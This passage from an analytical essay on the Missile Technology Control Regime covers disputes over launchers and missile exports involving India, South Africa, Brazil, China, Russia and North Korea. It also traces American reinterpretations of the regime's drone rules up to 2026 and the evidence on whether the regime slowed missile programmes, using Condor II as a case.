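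Moscow considered the sale consistent with its promise, but Washington considered it a clear violation. In May 1992 the United States sanctioned the Indian Space Research Organisation and the Russian supplier. It offered India nothing, but it could offer Russia commercial launches of Western satellites and a place in the international space station, both of which Russia wanted. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology, and in September it signed an agreement that let it into the launch market. Bowen mentions later reports that Russia had kept transferring the technology that year until the work was 60 to 80 per cent complete.

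Opposing Russia's sale of a hydrogen engine production line to India was an odd way to control missiles. Hydrogen engines are among the least practical for a missile, while the solid-fuel stage, one of the most practical, was already in the Agni. The Americans were following the rule as written, which covers large rocket engines regardless of fuel or purpose and bans exports of factories altogether. They also had to consider the precedent. If Russia could sell India a production line because the engine was a poor weapon, the next seller could make the same claim about a better one.

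India successfully flew its own cryogenic engine in January 2014, about two decades after the compromise, and kept developing the Agni in the meantime. Bowen believed in 1997 that the missile programme would have been much further along without the embargo, which is plausible but hard to test. India joined the regime in 2016 and kept its launchers and nuclear missiles. The last obstacle was Italy, which had blocked India's application because of a dispute over the arrest of two Italian servicemen, according to *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021).

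### South Africa gives up its rocket

South Africa's white minority government said it was building a space launcher, with help from Israel. In September 1991 the United States announced sanctions against South Africa for importing ballistic missile technology, and Israeli officials admitted supplying Jericho missiles. The government's claim was hard to believe because it had also secretly built six nuclear bombs, which it acknowledged only in March 1993, after dismantling them.

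According to Sokolski, who was one of the American negotiators, South Africa's ambassador protested that the rocket was peaceful, and President de Klerk telephoned President Bush, who hadn't heard about the sanctions and wasn't pleased. Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, quickly offered a deal without consulting the Pentagon. South Africa could keep its launcher and escape the sanctions if it accepted some form of inspection, renounced military missiles and followed the regime's export rules.

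Sokolski thought inspections would achieve little. Launchers and long-range missiles come off nearly identical production lines, so inspectors might see the diversion but would have no time to stop it. Peter Zimmerman, another contributor to Hayes's book, saw no insurmountable technical barrier to telling space launches from missile tests. But they were worried about different things. Observers can tell from a rocket's flight what it has just done, which helps if the fear is secret testing, whereas Sokolski feared that a future government could turn a stock of finished stages into missiles.

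He relied on an economic argument instead. A Pentagon-commissioned RAND study had found that new launchers could not pay for themselves because the market was small and already had too many suppliers. If South Africa went ahead, it would lose money and be tempted to recover it by selling the technology. The Americans withdrew Bartholomew's offer and took this argument to Cape Town. At dinner the foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what his country would get for dropping the rocket. Sokolski replied that it would get back the money and people tied up in the project, up to a billion dollars and more than a thousand trained engineers.

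The South African government stopped subsidising the rocket and told its managers to make it profitable. They spent about a year looking for customers in Europe and found almost none. Meanwhile, International Monetary Fund officials indicated that continued funding would make new loans difficult. Botha announced the end of the programme on 30 June 1993. South Africa had got rid of the key components and facilities by 1995, according to Van Diepen, and it joined the regime that year.

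Sokolski was describing his own success, but Bowen gives similar reasons. South Africa's officials said they wanted to allay suspicions and join the regime, and that building boosters was not the most economical option. South Africa was unusually easy to persuade because its economy was shrinking under sanctions and its transition to majority rule would need a lot of foreign money. The United States used the same approach on Taiwan and South Korea, which both suspended their launcher projects. South Korea soon asked to be released from its promise and now launches satellites on its own rocket.

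### The American debate of 1993

While the Americans were persuading South Africa to give up its rocket, they were arguing among themselves about whether to help Italy, Spain and Australia, all partners in the regime, build their own. In 1992 the three countries were planning small launchers, and American companies applied for 14 licences to help them. Shearer reconstructs the dispute from interviews with officials.

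The State Department wanted to approve the licences. Its officials argued that the buyers were allies who posed no risk, and that peaceful launchers would be a good reward for joining the regime. Some also expected the projects to collapse for lack of money. The Defense Department replied that there was no important technical difference between launchers and missiles, that approving these sales would make it hard to refuse others, and that it had just spent years persuading other countries to give up launchers. Several committees failed to agree, and in early January 1993 officials decided to leave the matter to the incoming Clinton administration. The State Department then got a paper to President Bush by another route, and he approved all 14 licences on his last night in office.

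Clinton's officials turned the exception into a policy when they proposed letting applicants to the regime keep their launchers. Once they joined, the United States would consider selling them controlled items for peaceful launcher programmes, case by case. It would still not support launchers in non-member countries. Bowen says the policy was meant partly to attract countries such as Brazil, Russia and South Africa and partly to help American companies compete. Senators John McCain and Jeff Bingaman objected that it would undermine efforts against missile proliferation, and Representative Jon Kyl called its results "potentially disastrous". Other critics feared that countries would join the regime to get bigger rockets.

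The policy came out less than three months after South Africa abandoned its launcher. Speier thought this hardly fair to South Africa, and reported that commentators in Argentina were asking whether their country should have kept its Condor missile by calling it a launcher. He considered the policy a favour to one country, Brazil, and objected that it depended on a line between offensive and peaceful rockets that no engineer could draw. Bowen compares the policy with the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Speier had opposed a missile treaty because he expected it to lead to that kind of bargain, and Washington had now proposed such a bargain without a treaty.

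### Brazil keeps its launcher

Brazil had been working on its satellite launcher, the VLS, since around 1980. It had earlier turned its Sonda sounding rockets into artillery rockets, and it sold weapons to Iran and Iraq. Speier cites Brazilian press reports from the early 1980s that the VLS was meant to give the country the option of a nuclear missile.

The regime badly hurt Brazil's programme. The United States refused to support it, France quietly dropped a plan to cooperate, and Brazilian officials complained in the late 1980s that the controls had delayed the programme by several years. Bowen thinks the embargo brought the VLS almost to a halt. The United States didn't always follow its own policy. Brazil had sent rocket casings there for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal, and the State Department allowed seven of them to go back. It argued that a refusal would weaken President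 Collor, who favoured non-proliferation. The Pentagon considered the return a clear violation, and the State Department later revoked the remaining permissions.

In June 1992 Bartholomew led a mission to Brazil. A cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) describes the space programme as the most sensitive issue throughout the talks. Days later the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992) reported that the United States had put Brazil on a list of countries that might manufacture rockets.

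The Clinton policy let Brazil keep the VLS if it gave up its military missiles and passed an export control law. Once it joined the regime, it could apply for the parts that the partners had been withholding. Brazil began changing its policies in early 1994, and the partners admitted it unanimously in Bonn in October 1995 (Bowen 1996, *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*). Washington had also waived sanctions over Russian help for the VLS in return for Russia's promise to stop helping.

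The critics' fears about Brazil have not come true, since it has not built long-range missiles. It never got a working launcher either. Its VLS rocket failed in flight in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 it caught fire on the launch pad and killed 21 people. The economists who called the project a poor use of money were probably right, but so were the diplomats who thought Brazil could be trusted with it.

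American officials have since moved further from the founders' view that purpose makes no difference. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* summarises a later memorandum under which the United States considers Category I launcher exports to selected and vetted partners case by case, including for commercial programmes. The general US policy is still not to support Category I military missiles abroad.

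### Buying the launch without the rocket

The best defence of the launcher rule is Speier's point that a country can pay somebody else to launch its satellites. This is usually cheaper than developing its own rockets. Sokolski claimed that every American launch company would have lost money if it, rather than the government, had paid to develop its rockets. A newcomer has to pay for development and still compete with those companies.

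Mahnken and Nolan suggested an international launch agency that would give countries access to space, ideally at attractive prices, if they promised not to build launchers. Nobody set one up. Hayes doubted that such offers would have much effect on the most determined missile builders, but thought they might influence undecided governments.

Launch customers have reason to worry that the seller will stop selling, as do people who can use an AI model only through its developer. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the satellite internet company OneWeb lost its place on Russian rockets, and 36 of its satellites were stranded at the launch site in Kazakhstan. It found new launches with SpaceX and with India, whose rocket had a cryogenic upper stage. India could offer these launches partly because it had ignored advice to stay out of the market. A government with a spy satellite must worry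 not only about delays but also about handing the satellite over to foreigners before the launch.

The regime's founding governments told Brazil and India that buying launches was good enough, but they didn't follow that advice themselves. Mahnken and Nolan describe Japan, one of the original seven, as strongly committed to independent access to space. It had relied on American rocket stages and was replacing them with its own H-II launcher, which it planned to market to other countries. Mahnken and Nolan also warn against judging launchers only by their profits, because governments want them for prestige and self-sufficiency too. The economic argument worked in South Africa, where officials had promised parliament that the rocket would make money. India, which had made no such promise, continued its program.

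This inequality adds to the complaint that the regime is a cartel. Alberque and Wright suggest sharing the benefits of space launches, such as communications and navigation, with less capable states. This is sensible, but it may not satisfy a country that wants to make rockets.

### Notice instead of denial

In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan and said it had launched a satellite. It had built the rocket outside the regime, so the partners had no sale to refuse. They began to look for rules that would apply to everyone who launches rockets, which led to the Hague Code of Conduct. According to Van Diepen, 93 states subscribed when it opened in November 2002.

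Subscribers give notice of launches and declare their policies every year. They also recognise that states may use a launcher programme to hide a missile programme, and they promise to be vigilant when helping with launcher programmes. The commitments are political, with no inspections or penalties.

Early drafts offered incentives to countries that gave up ballistic missiles. At a meeting in Paris in February 2002, governments replaced "incentives" with "cooperation", and the final text says only that states "may wish to consider" it. According to Van Diepen, the drafters feared that governments with dangerous programmes would join to get help with their rockets or to make those rockets look respectable. By making the change, they gave up the chance to promise launches to states that did not build their own launchers.

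The Code and the regime both treat launchers and missiles alike, but the Code's launch rules address a different danger, that a launch will be mistaken for an attack. For the first few minutes a launcher looks much like a long-range missile to a foreign radar crew, and advance notice makes that mistake less likely. Governments find the notice rules easier to accept because they do nothing to stop a country learning how to build either.

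Even so, launch notices have become a source of conflict. In July 2026 China test-fired a strategic missile from a submarine into the Pacific and told several Pacific nations only hours beforehand. The following month 41 states, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, issued a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, as Gokce (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency. They asked nuclear-weapon states to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range missiles or space launchers, and to state the type of missile, the launch area and the planned path. They stressed that giving notice would not constrain anyone's military development. China, which has never subscribed to the Code, rejected the statement, and its ambassador said that other countries should not use China's goodwill in giving notice for geopolitical purposes.

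## What happened when members and outsiders broke ranks?

China had never subscribed to the Code, so it broke no promise when it rejected the joint statement on launch notices. But in 1992 it agreed to follow the missile regime's export rules without joining, and American officials have accused Chinese companies of ignoring them ever since.

Britain and France sold a Gulf state a cruise missile that the United States considered too capable to export. Russia joined the regime while Russian companies were reportedly helping Iran build missiles. North Korea accepted no rules and sold missiles to anyone who could pay. The United States, which did more than any other government to create the regime, has repeatedly reinterpreted it since 2020 to make its own exports easier.

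### Sanctions, pressure and the offer of membership

The regime had no penalties of its own, so the United States imposed most of the punishments. The main sanctions law, which Congress passed in late 1990, penalises foreign companies and agencies that help a country outside the regime acquire missiles above the 500 kg and 300 km limits. A company that supplies Category II parts for such a missile loses American government contracts and export licences for missile technology for two years. If it supplies Category I items, the ban lasts at least two years and covers nearly all American goods that need an export licence. The president can sometimes also block its sales to the United States, and he can waive the penalties for national security reasons.

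The law has little effect on companies that don't want American goods, contracts or customers. It also exempts exports that a partner's government has approved, as Speier reminded senators in 1997. A Chinese company could therefore lose its American licences for selling a missile, but a French or Russian company with its government's permission could not.

American diplomats also used membership as a reward. In 1994 they refused to let Russia join because it had exported Category II items to China, India and Libya, and had carried missile equipment from North Korea to Syria. Russian missile experts were also reportedly in China, North Korea and Iran. The partners have never published their criteria for admission, but American officials testified that applicants had to be able to control their missile exports and to have stopped the objectionable ones.

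An applicant had a good reason to behave until it joined. Afterwards the partners had much less influence over it, because the regime has no procedure for expelling members. Speier listed what an unreliable member would gain, including access to shared information, a veto over decisions, easier access to missile technology and protection from American sanctions.

### The M-11 and the missing 20 kilometres

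China's M-11 is a solid-fuel ballistic missile carried on a truck. Its makers offered it for export with an advertised range of about 280 km and a payload of 800 kg, which put it 20 km below the 300 km range limit for Category I. Pakistan ordered it in the late 1980s.

American officials replied that the M-11 would fly much farther with a lighter payload. The formula used earlier for the imaginary full-size missile gives a rough estimate of the difference. Published estimates put the M-11's launch weight at about 3,800 kg. If its engine and its losses to gravity and air resistance resemble those of the imaginary missile, it must burn about 2,570 kg of propellant to carry 800 kg 280 km. With the same propellant and a 500 kg payload, it would fly about 460 km.

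China could point out that the founders had not defined range or payload. But the 1987 rule already covered whatever a rocket was "capable of delivering", not only its advertised payload.

In June 1991 the Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese state companies for helping Pakistan with the M-11 missile. China promised that November to observe the regime's guidelines and repeated the promise in writing in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March. Later that year American newspapers reported intelligence that China had shipped about 30 M-11s to Pakistan.

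The Clinton administration then had to decide whether it could prove that China had delivered complete missiles, which would have triggered the heavier Category I sanctions. In August 1993 officials found only that China had supplied Category II items, and they imposed the lighter sanctions on Chinese aerospace organisations and Pakistan's defence ministry. Even these were expensive for American makers of communications satellites, who lobbied hard for relief because their satellites contained parts on the regime's list and could not be sent to China for launch.

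In October 1994 China settled the dispute over the range and payload limit by agreeing not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, and the United States lifted the sanctions. By accepting the word "inherently", China conceded the American point about lighter payloads. But the promise covered only complete ground-to-ground missiles, and in 1996 American newspapers reported that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory near Rawalpindi. The Guidelines would have forbidden such help outright.

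In November 2000, China made a broader promise not to help any country develop ballistic missiles above the regime's limits. In return, the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. China published its own missile export controls in 2002 and applied to join the regime two years later.

Brockmann and colleagues attribute this shift partly to American pressure and sanctions over missile transfers to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria. They also think China had economic reasons, since it was joining world supply chains in which export controls were normal. Sanctions probably helped change Chinese policy, but slowly. China made each promise after a delivery, and the United States lifted or waived its sanctions in return, so Pakistan kept whatever it had already received.

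The promises did not end the trade either. Ford, the American official responsible for the subject, wrote in 2020 that Chinese "entities" were still the main source of missile-related equipment for Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. By then the dispute was over parts and private traders, and few cases depended on a missile's range.

### A cruise missile for the Gulf

Storm Shadow is an air-launched cruise missile that an Anglo-French company developed in the 1990s. It flies low to its target and carries a warhead of about 450 kg. France calls its version SCALP. In 1998 the United Arab Emirates ordered an export model named Black Shaheen to go with new French fighters.

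The makers say only that Storm Shadow can fly more than 250 km. Taken at face value, its stated range and payload are just under both of the regime's limits. But a cruise missile flies farther at high altitude, and the Annex now counts equipment such as decoys and arming mechanisms as part of the payload. The American government objected that Black Shaheen was a Category I missile. Britain and France maintained that the sale was consistent with the regime and went ahead.

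The exporting governments could defend the missile sale to the Emirates in two ways. They could argue that, by their own measurements, the missile was below the limits, or they could accept that it was above them and call the sale one of the "rare occasions" that the Guidelines allow. Both arguments were hard to refute in 1998 because the partners had not agreed how to measure a cruise missile's range and the Guidelines leave the decision to the exporting government. France's usual test was whether the buyer had a nuclear weapons programme, and the Emirates had none.

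The United States could not use its sanctions law, because two partners had approved the sale. The Emirates received their missiles, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar later bought others from the same family. The 2002 definitions made the first defence much harder to use, but the "rare occasions" defence remains available. When Britain and France gave these missiles to Ukraine in 2023, the public debate was mostly about whether Russia would escalate the war, and hardly anyone mentioned the regime.

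### Russia inside the regime

Russia promised to follow the regime's rules in 1993, as part of the settlement over its rocket engines for India, and became a full partner in August 1995. Speier's 1997 testimony consists largely of public reports of exports by Russians around that time.

In November 1995, three months after Russia joined the regime, guidance equipment from old submarine missiles reached Iraq. By February 1996 Russian firms were signing contracts to help Iran make liquid-fuelled ballistic missiles. From May the United States protested to Russia and Ukraine over their talks with China about technology from the SS-18, one of the largest Soviet intercontinental missiles. Also in 1996, somebody in Russia sent Armenia eight Scud launchers and between 24 and 32 missiles. In 1997 Israeli officials said that Russia was helping Iran produce a missile like the old Soviet SS-4, and that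 Iran had tested an engine for it.

Speier used only public reports and said that he could not guarantee their accuracy. Some unnamed American officials considered the intelligence on the SS-4 weaker than the intelligence on Russian transfers of Scud production technology to Iran. The Armenian case is the best supported, because the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee had called the export illegal.

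It was also unclear how much the Russian government knew. American officials thought the shipment to Iraq might have been unauthorised, and one suggested the transfers to Iran might be beyond Moscow's control. But Israel reported that Russia had offered to stop helping Iran in exchange for economic favours, which suggests somebody in authority could have stopped it. Well-connected Russians also threatened to export missiles if NATO expanded eastward. Speier thought it made little difference to Russia's membership whether the government was unwilling or unable to control its exports, because a partner has to be both willing and able.

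If the reports were accurate, the missile sales violated the presumption of denial, and the transfers of production technology may have violated the absolute ban on exporting factories. But the partners could not expel Russia, and American law did not punish exports that Moscow had approved. Speier suggested that Russia leave the regime voluntarily until it could comply. He also proposed that Congress allow space cooperation only if the president certified Russia's good behaviour. He estimated that the 1993 settlement was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Russian space programme.

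In June 1998 President Clinton vetoed a bill to sanction foreign companies that helped Iran's missile programme. The following month Iran tested the Shahab-3, which closely resembled a North Korean missile, and Clinton used his own powers to sanction seven Russian organisations. In 2000 a new law barred NASA from making certain payments to Russia for the space station unless the president certified that Russia was working to prevent such help to Iran. Congress had to make an exception in 2005 because NASA expected to retire the space shuttle and would need to buy seats on Russian rockets.

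Russia held the regime's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine, another partner, in February 2022. It kept the chair until that October and has remained a partner since. Brockmann and colleagues describe a near-total breakdown in relations between Russia and the Western partners, although the technical experts continued to meet.

### Sellers who had promised nothing

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the So San, a freighter in the Arabian Sea, and found 15 Scud missiles under a cargo of cement. North Korea had sold them to Yemen. A Scud can carry far more than 500 kg over 300 km, so a partner following the Guidelines would have refused the sale. But North Korea had never accepted the Guidelines, and Yemen had not promised to avoid buying missiles. The American government concluded that it had no legal right to keep the cargo, so it let the ship continue. Yemen's missile stocks later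 came under the control of the Houthi movement and its allies, who fired a Scud at Saudi Arabia in 2015.

Sanctions were of little use against North Korea. In 1998, after Pakistan tested a missile based on a North Korean design, the United States sanctioned the North Korean exporter and the Pakistani laboratory that received the technology. But North Korea had almost no legal trade with the United States to cut off, and missile exports were one of its few sources of foreign currency. The prospect of joining the regime gave it no incentive to stop exporting either.

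North Korea's customers included Iran, which then became a supplier itself. Ford blamed Iran for transferring missile technology to Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. Since 2022 Russia has used large numbers of Iranian Shahed drones against Ukraine, and later began making its own. A Shahed can fly more than 1,000 km but carries only about 50 kg, so it belongs in Category II. In September 2024 the United States said that Iran had also sent Russia Fath-360 ballistic missiles, whose range of about 120 km is too short for either of the regime's numerical categories.

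The North Korean missiles that Russia began firing at Ukraine around the end of 2023 are well within Category I, since they can fly several hundred kilometres with a warhead of about half a tonne. Since 2006 the UN Security Council has forbidden every country to buy missiles from North Korea. Russia voted for that ban, but in March 2024 it used its veto to shut down the panel of experts that reported on violations.

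Russia's purchases broke the Security Council's rule but not the missile regime's, because the Guidelines apply to what a partner sells. The founders assumed that partners would be the sellers and poorer countries with fewer missiles would be the buyers. They didn't plan for a partner with one of the world's largest missile industries to import weapons from countries the regime was supposed to hold back. CSIS comments that "the game may be up" when past targets of nonproliferation become proliferators.

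### The United States rereads the rule

The United States had made exceptions to its own policy for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all partners in the regime. It also agreed to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kg for more than 1,000 km. Brockmann and colleagues found no partner that had publicly questioned the Tomahawk decision, though China criticised it.

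American officials went beyond individual exceptions and proposed moving slower drones out of Category I. They circulated a paper at the partners' annual meeting in 2017 and made a formal proposal in March 2018. The proposal included a way of measuring a drone's speed and a definition of "cruise missile" to distinguish cruise missiles from drones. Ford says the partners discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts, two annual meetings and two other regime meetings. Many supported it, but it stalled, mainly because Russia opposed it.

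On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change alone, treating selected drones with a maximum speed below 800 km per hour as Category II. This removed the strong presumption of denial on their export. Cruise missiles and fast combat drones stayed in Category I, and the United States continued to refuse exports of factories and production technology for complete Category I drones.

Ford defended the policy by arguing that the old rule had become harmful, because it kept partners out of a growing market while China and other outsiders sold whatever they liked. He also expected more American sales to benefit nonproliferation overall, because an American seller would attach conditions and monitor how the drones were used.

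He also argued that the policy complied with the Guidelines, because an exporter can rebut their presumption of denial, just as a prosecutor can rebut the presumption of innocence. The partners had rarely explained when they considered the presumption of denial rebutted, and he thought most observers had mistakenly come to treat it as a prohibition. He preferred to state publicly when the United States would set it aside.

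Ford is right about the word "presumption", but the Guidelines also say that Category I exports should happen only on "rare occasions", and the 2020 policy decided the question in advance for a whole class of aircraft. According to Reuters (2025), Saudi Arabia alone has since asked for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, which are slow enough to qualify. Ford's argument about the market is stronger, although it applies less well to Türkiye, one of the competitors American officials usually name. Türkiye is a partner in the regime, and its best-known export drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg, so the strong presumption of denial does not normally apply to it.

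The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, and both it and the second Trump administration went further. The table lists the main American changes.

| Date | Exports affected | New treatment | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Selected drones slower than 800 km/h | Treated as Category II | Category I treatment of cruise missiles and faster drones |
| January 2025 | Category I missiles, drones and launchers for selected partners with strong export controls | More freedom to approve sales case by case | Presumption of denial; no exports of complete factories |
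| September 2025 | Military drones | Reviewed like crewed fighter aircraft | Rules for missiles and launchers |
| January 2026 | Civil drones with a range of at least 300 km or large spraying systems | No individual licence for close allies that meet certain conditions | Licences for drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km |
| August 2026 | Civil drones that fly for less than 3 hours and less than 300 km | No licence for most destinations | Missile controls on drones with a range of at least 300 km |

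President Biden signed the January 2025 memorandum 17 days before he left office. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) links it to AUKUS, the Australian, British and American defence partnership. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the memorandum took effect at once but that the government had not released its full text, so other partners could not see exactly what it permitted. According to Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Missile Technology* (2025), the memorandum excluded transfers of complete factories that would let a buyer make a Category I system on its own. CSIS considers it broader than either Trump change because it covers missiles as well as drones, but could not tell whether officials had meaningfully applied it.

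The decision of 15 September 2025 departs further from the regime's text. Ford had kept drones inside the regime and argued about how to apply its rule. The United States now reviews them as if they were F-16 fighters, under its general policy on arms sales. The Guidelines exempt crewed aircraft but not uncrewed ones, so the comparison with fighters has no basis in the text, though it may make military sense. According to CSIS, one reason for the change is that officials in 2020 left the details to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, whose procedures added delays and conditions. An official quoted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu 2025) said the United States wanted to become the leading drone supplier, ahead of Turkey and China.

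The 2026 changes are less of a departure because they cover Category II drones, where governments have more discretion, so the United States did not have to reinterpret anything to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), an interim rule issued in January, lets exporters send certain civil Category II drones to close allies without individual licences, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). These include drones that can spray more than 20 litres, which the partners control because somebody could use them to spread chemical or biological agents.

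The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a final rule in August. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that the rule freed many short-endurance drones from licensing but kept stricter controls on those carrying certain cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Officials worried that an adversary might buy a cheap drone to remove its expensive parts.

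China revised its drone controls two months later, again without joining the regime. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) says that from 18 November exporters need a licence for certain drones, autopilots, engines and technology. A Chinese spokesperson gave nonproliferation obligations as one reason, but the government described the change as an adjustment of existing measures, so the controls may not be stricter overall.

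### Should the presumption of denial go?

Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS paper, considers all the American changes too timid. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, while keeping the no-undercut rule and the Annex as a list of goods to withhold from hostile countries. He also wants the United States to help allies build missiles, for example by assisting Japan and Australia with Tomahawk factories. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other groups of allies. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, also calls the regime a barrier to cooperation and would discard such controls if reform failed.

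Karako's main argument is that allies need large numbers of accurate conventional missiles to deter Russia and China, and that allies without them may want nuclear weapons instead. As evidence, he cites former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, who suggested soon after Russia invaded Ukraine that Japan might need to share American nuclear weapons. This is weak support, because Abe was reacting to the invasion, not to a refusal to sell Japan missiles. The United States has since agreed to sell Japan up to 400 Tomahawks, so the presumption of denial has not stopped a close ally from getting long-range missiles. It has probably slowed the process, and it remains a serious obstacle to building missiles jointly.

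One argument for keeping the rule is that exceptions set precedents. Less than seven years after Van Diepen warned that an exception for drones could spread to missiles, the United States loosened its own missile controls, though it cited its allies' needs and the partners as a group have not followed. If the United States routinely approved missile sales to its friends, it would find it harder to object when Russia or China sold missiles to theirs.

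Allies can also pass technology on. According to Karako's paper, Taiwan tested a ballistic missile in 1978 that allegedly derived from the American Lance, through designs Israel had supplied. The ban on exporting factories is meant to prevent this, because a state that can make missiles can also sell them. Karako's proposal to help allies produce missiles therefore carries more risk than his proposal to sell them finished ones.

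The case for loosening the rules is stronger for slow surveillance drones. The Congressional Research Service cites RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down the danger of states using drones to develop cruise missiles, and it says the new policy's effect on proliferation is uncertain. Dent and Rumley, analysts at the Washington Institute, a think tank, welcome the 2025 reinterpretation but want updated standards and strong safeguards to accompany it. Their position seems the most reasonable one for drones, though it would still leave the United States setting the standards alone unless Russia stopped blocking changes to the regime's standards.

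### Which departures did the most harm

Transfers of production technology probably did more harm than sales of finished missiles. Britain and France sold the Emirates a limited stock of missiles without the means to make more. China and North Korea helped Pakistan build a missile industry. North Korea also helped Iran build one, and reports Speier collected suggest that Russians did too. Iran now arms Russia, Hezbollah and the Houthis. The regime's founders had foreseen this danger and made factories the only export they banned completely, but governments had more reason to break this ban in secret than any other.

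Among these suppliers, the outsiders were the hardest to influence. Sanctions worked best on China, which wanted to launch American satellites and have access to world markets. Russia also had something to lose from sanctions. North Korea had not promised to follow the regime's limits and had little trade for sanctions to disrupt.

The American reinterpretations have done little direct harm so far, because most of the buyers are allies and the United States still refuses to export complete factories. The main damage is to American diplomacy. Washington supplied most of the regime's enforcement, and its officials now have to persuade other governments to accept an unwelcome reading of rules that the United States has reinterpreted for itself several times. Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response to the 2020 change as muted, perhaps because other partners did not mind or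 saw no point in objecting.

The threshold made some departures easier because manufacturers could design or advertise missiles just below it, and several did. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia and India developed, had an official range of 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016. India then tested versions that flew more than 400 km. This was partly a success for the regime, since buyers got shorter-range missiles than the makers could have built. But where a missile met the limit only in its stated specifications, as the M-11 did, a buyer could exceed the limit by fitting a lighter warhead.

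Range and payload are a poor measure of how dangerous a drone is, which gave the United States a respectable reason to set the rule aside for drones. The numbers mattered much less in the most damaging cases, since nobody claimed that a production line for a 2,000 km missile fell below a 300 km limit. Governments accused of such transfers usually denied them or blamed companies they said they could not control, and a more precise threshold would not have ruled out either defense.

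## Did the regime slow the spread of missiles?

The regime is worth copying only if it worked. Its many violations don't prove that it failed, because a rule that governments sometimes break can still reduce trade. Most researchers who have studied it think it slowed long-range ballistic missile programmes and helped end several, but did little about cruise missiles or about governments willing to pay a high price for ballistic ones. They disagree about how much credit it deserves, because the Cold War ended soon after the regime began.

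### What a test would need

To test the regime, a researcher would start by counting missile programmes before and after 1987. They would have to decide whether a country that buys finished Scuds counts the same as one that designs its own missiles, and whether a satellite launcher counts at all. The count would also not show delays, since a programme that takes twenty years instead of ten still counts as one.

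Measuring the regime's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose 20 countries had long-range programmes in 1987 and 8 had them 25 years later. If ten of the twelve that stopped would have done so anyway, because they ran out of money or made peace with their neighbours, the regime stopped only two. Researchers usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing the countries it affected with similar countries it didn't. No such comparison group exists here, because the founders applied the rules to nearly every buyer from the same day.

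The regime's effect is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. In its first decade, Argentina and South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory; and the UN ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). A government that had renounced nuclear weapons found it easier to give up the missiles that might have carried them. The United States could also have used sanctions and aid without the regime.

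No study meets this standard. *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, says there is almost no theoretical or empirical scholarship on ballistic missiles. The evidence consists of case histories, rough counts and a little statistical work. The case histories are the most informative because they can show how refused exports affected a particular project.

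### Condor II

The Condor II was a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq to build a ballistic missile with a range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina was developing the rocket and described it as a satellite launcher.

At first the regime failed to stop the project. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European companies were supplying technology and expertise, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. Bowen says that Italy and West Germany had lax export controls because their trade policies favoured exports. Suppliers in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined the regime, were also helping. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project was meant to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

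The partners held their first policy meeting in Rome that September and stressed the need to restrain the Condor II. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their controls and helped them do so. Congress passed a sanctions law in 1990 partly because it was especially concerned about the companies from partner countries that had supplied the project. American officials also told Argentina, as they later told South Africa, that a launcher would never pay for itself. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990 and joined the regime in 1993.

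Bowen attributes Argentina's decision largely to the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a consultant to two UN expert panels on missiles, argues in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* (2007) that political change at home and a safer region mattered at least as much. Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid and had a "cold peace" with Israel, so it chose to challenge Israel's weapons through diplomacy. Iraq left the project to pursue an ambitious missile programme of its own, which took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle.

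Both accounts can be right about Argentina. President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, wanted close relations with Washington, which is partly why American pressure worked on him. But he would have had less reason to stop if European companies had kept delivering, and the regime gave Washington an agreed rule to hold their governments to. Iraq is a harder case because it was the most dangerous customer and didn't give up. But it went to war in 1991 with modified Scuds, which flew about 600 km with a reduced warhead and were much less capable than the missile it had wanted. The regime probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for cutting off the Condor's suppliers, though this took about two years and a public scandal.

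### Counting missile states

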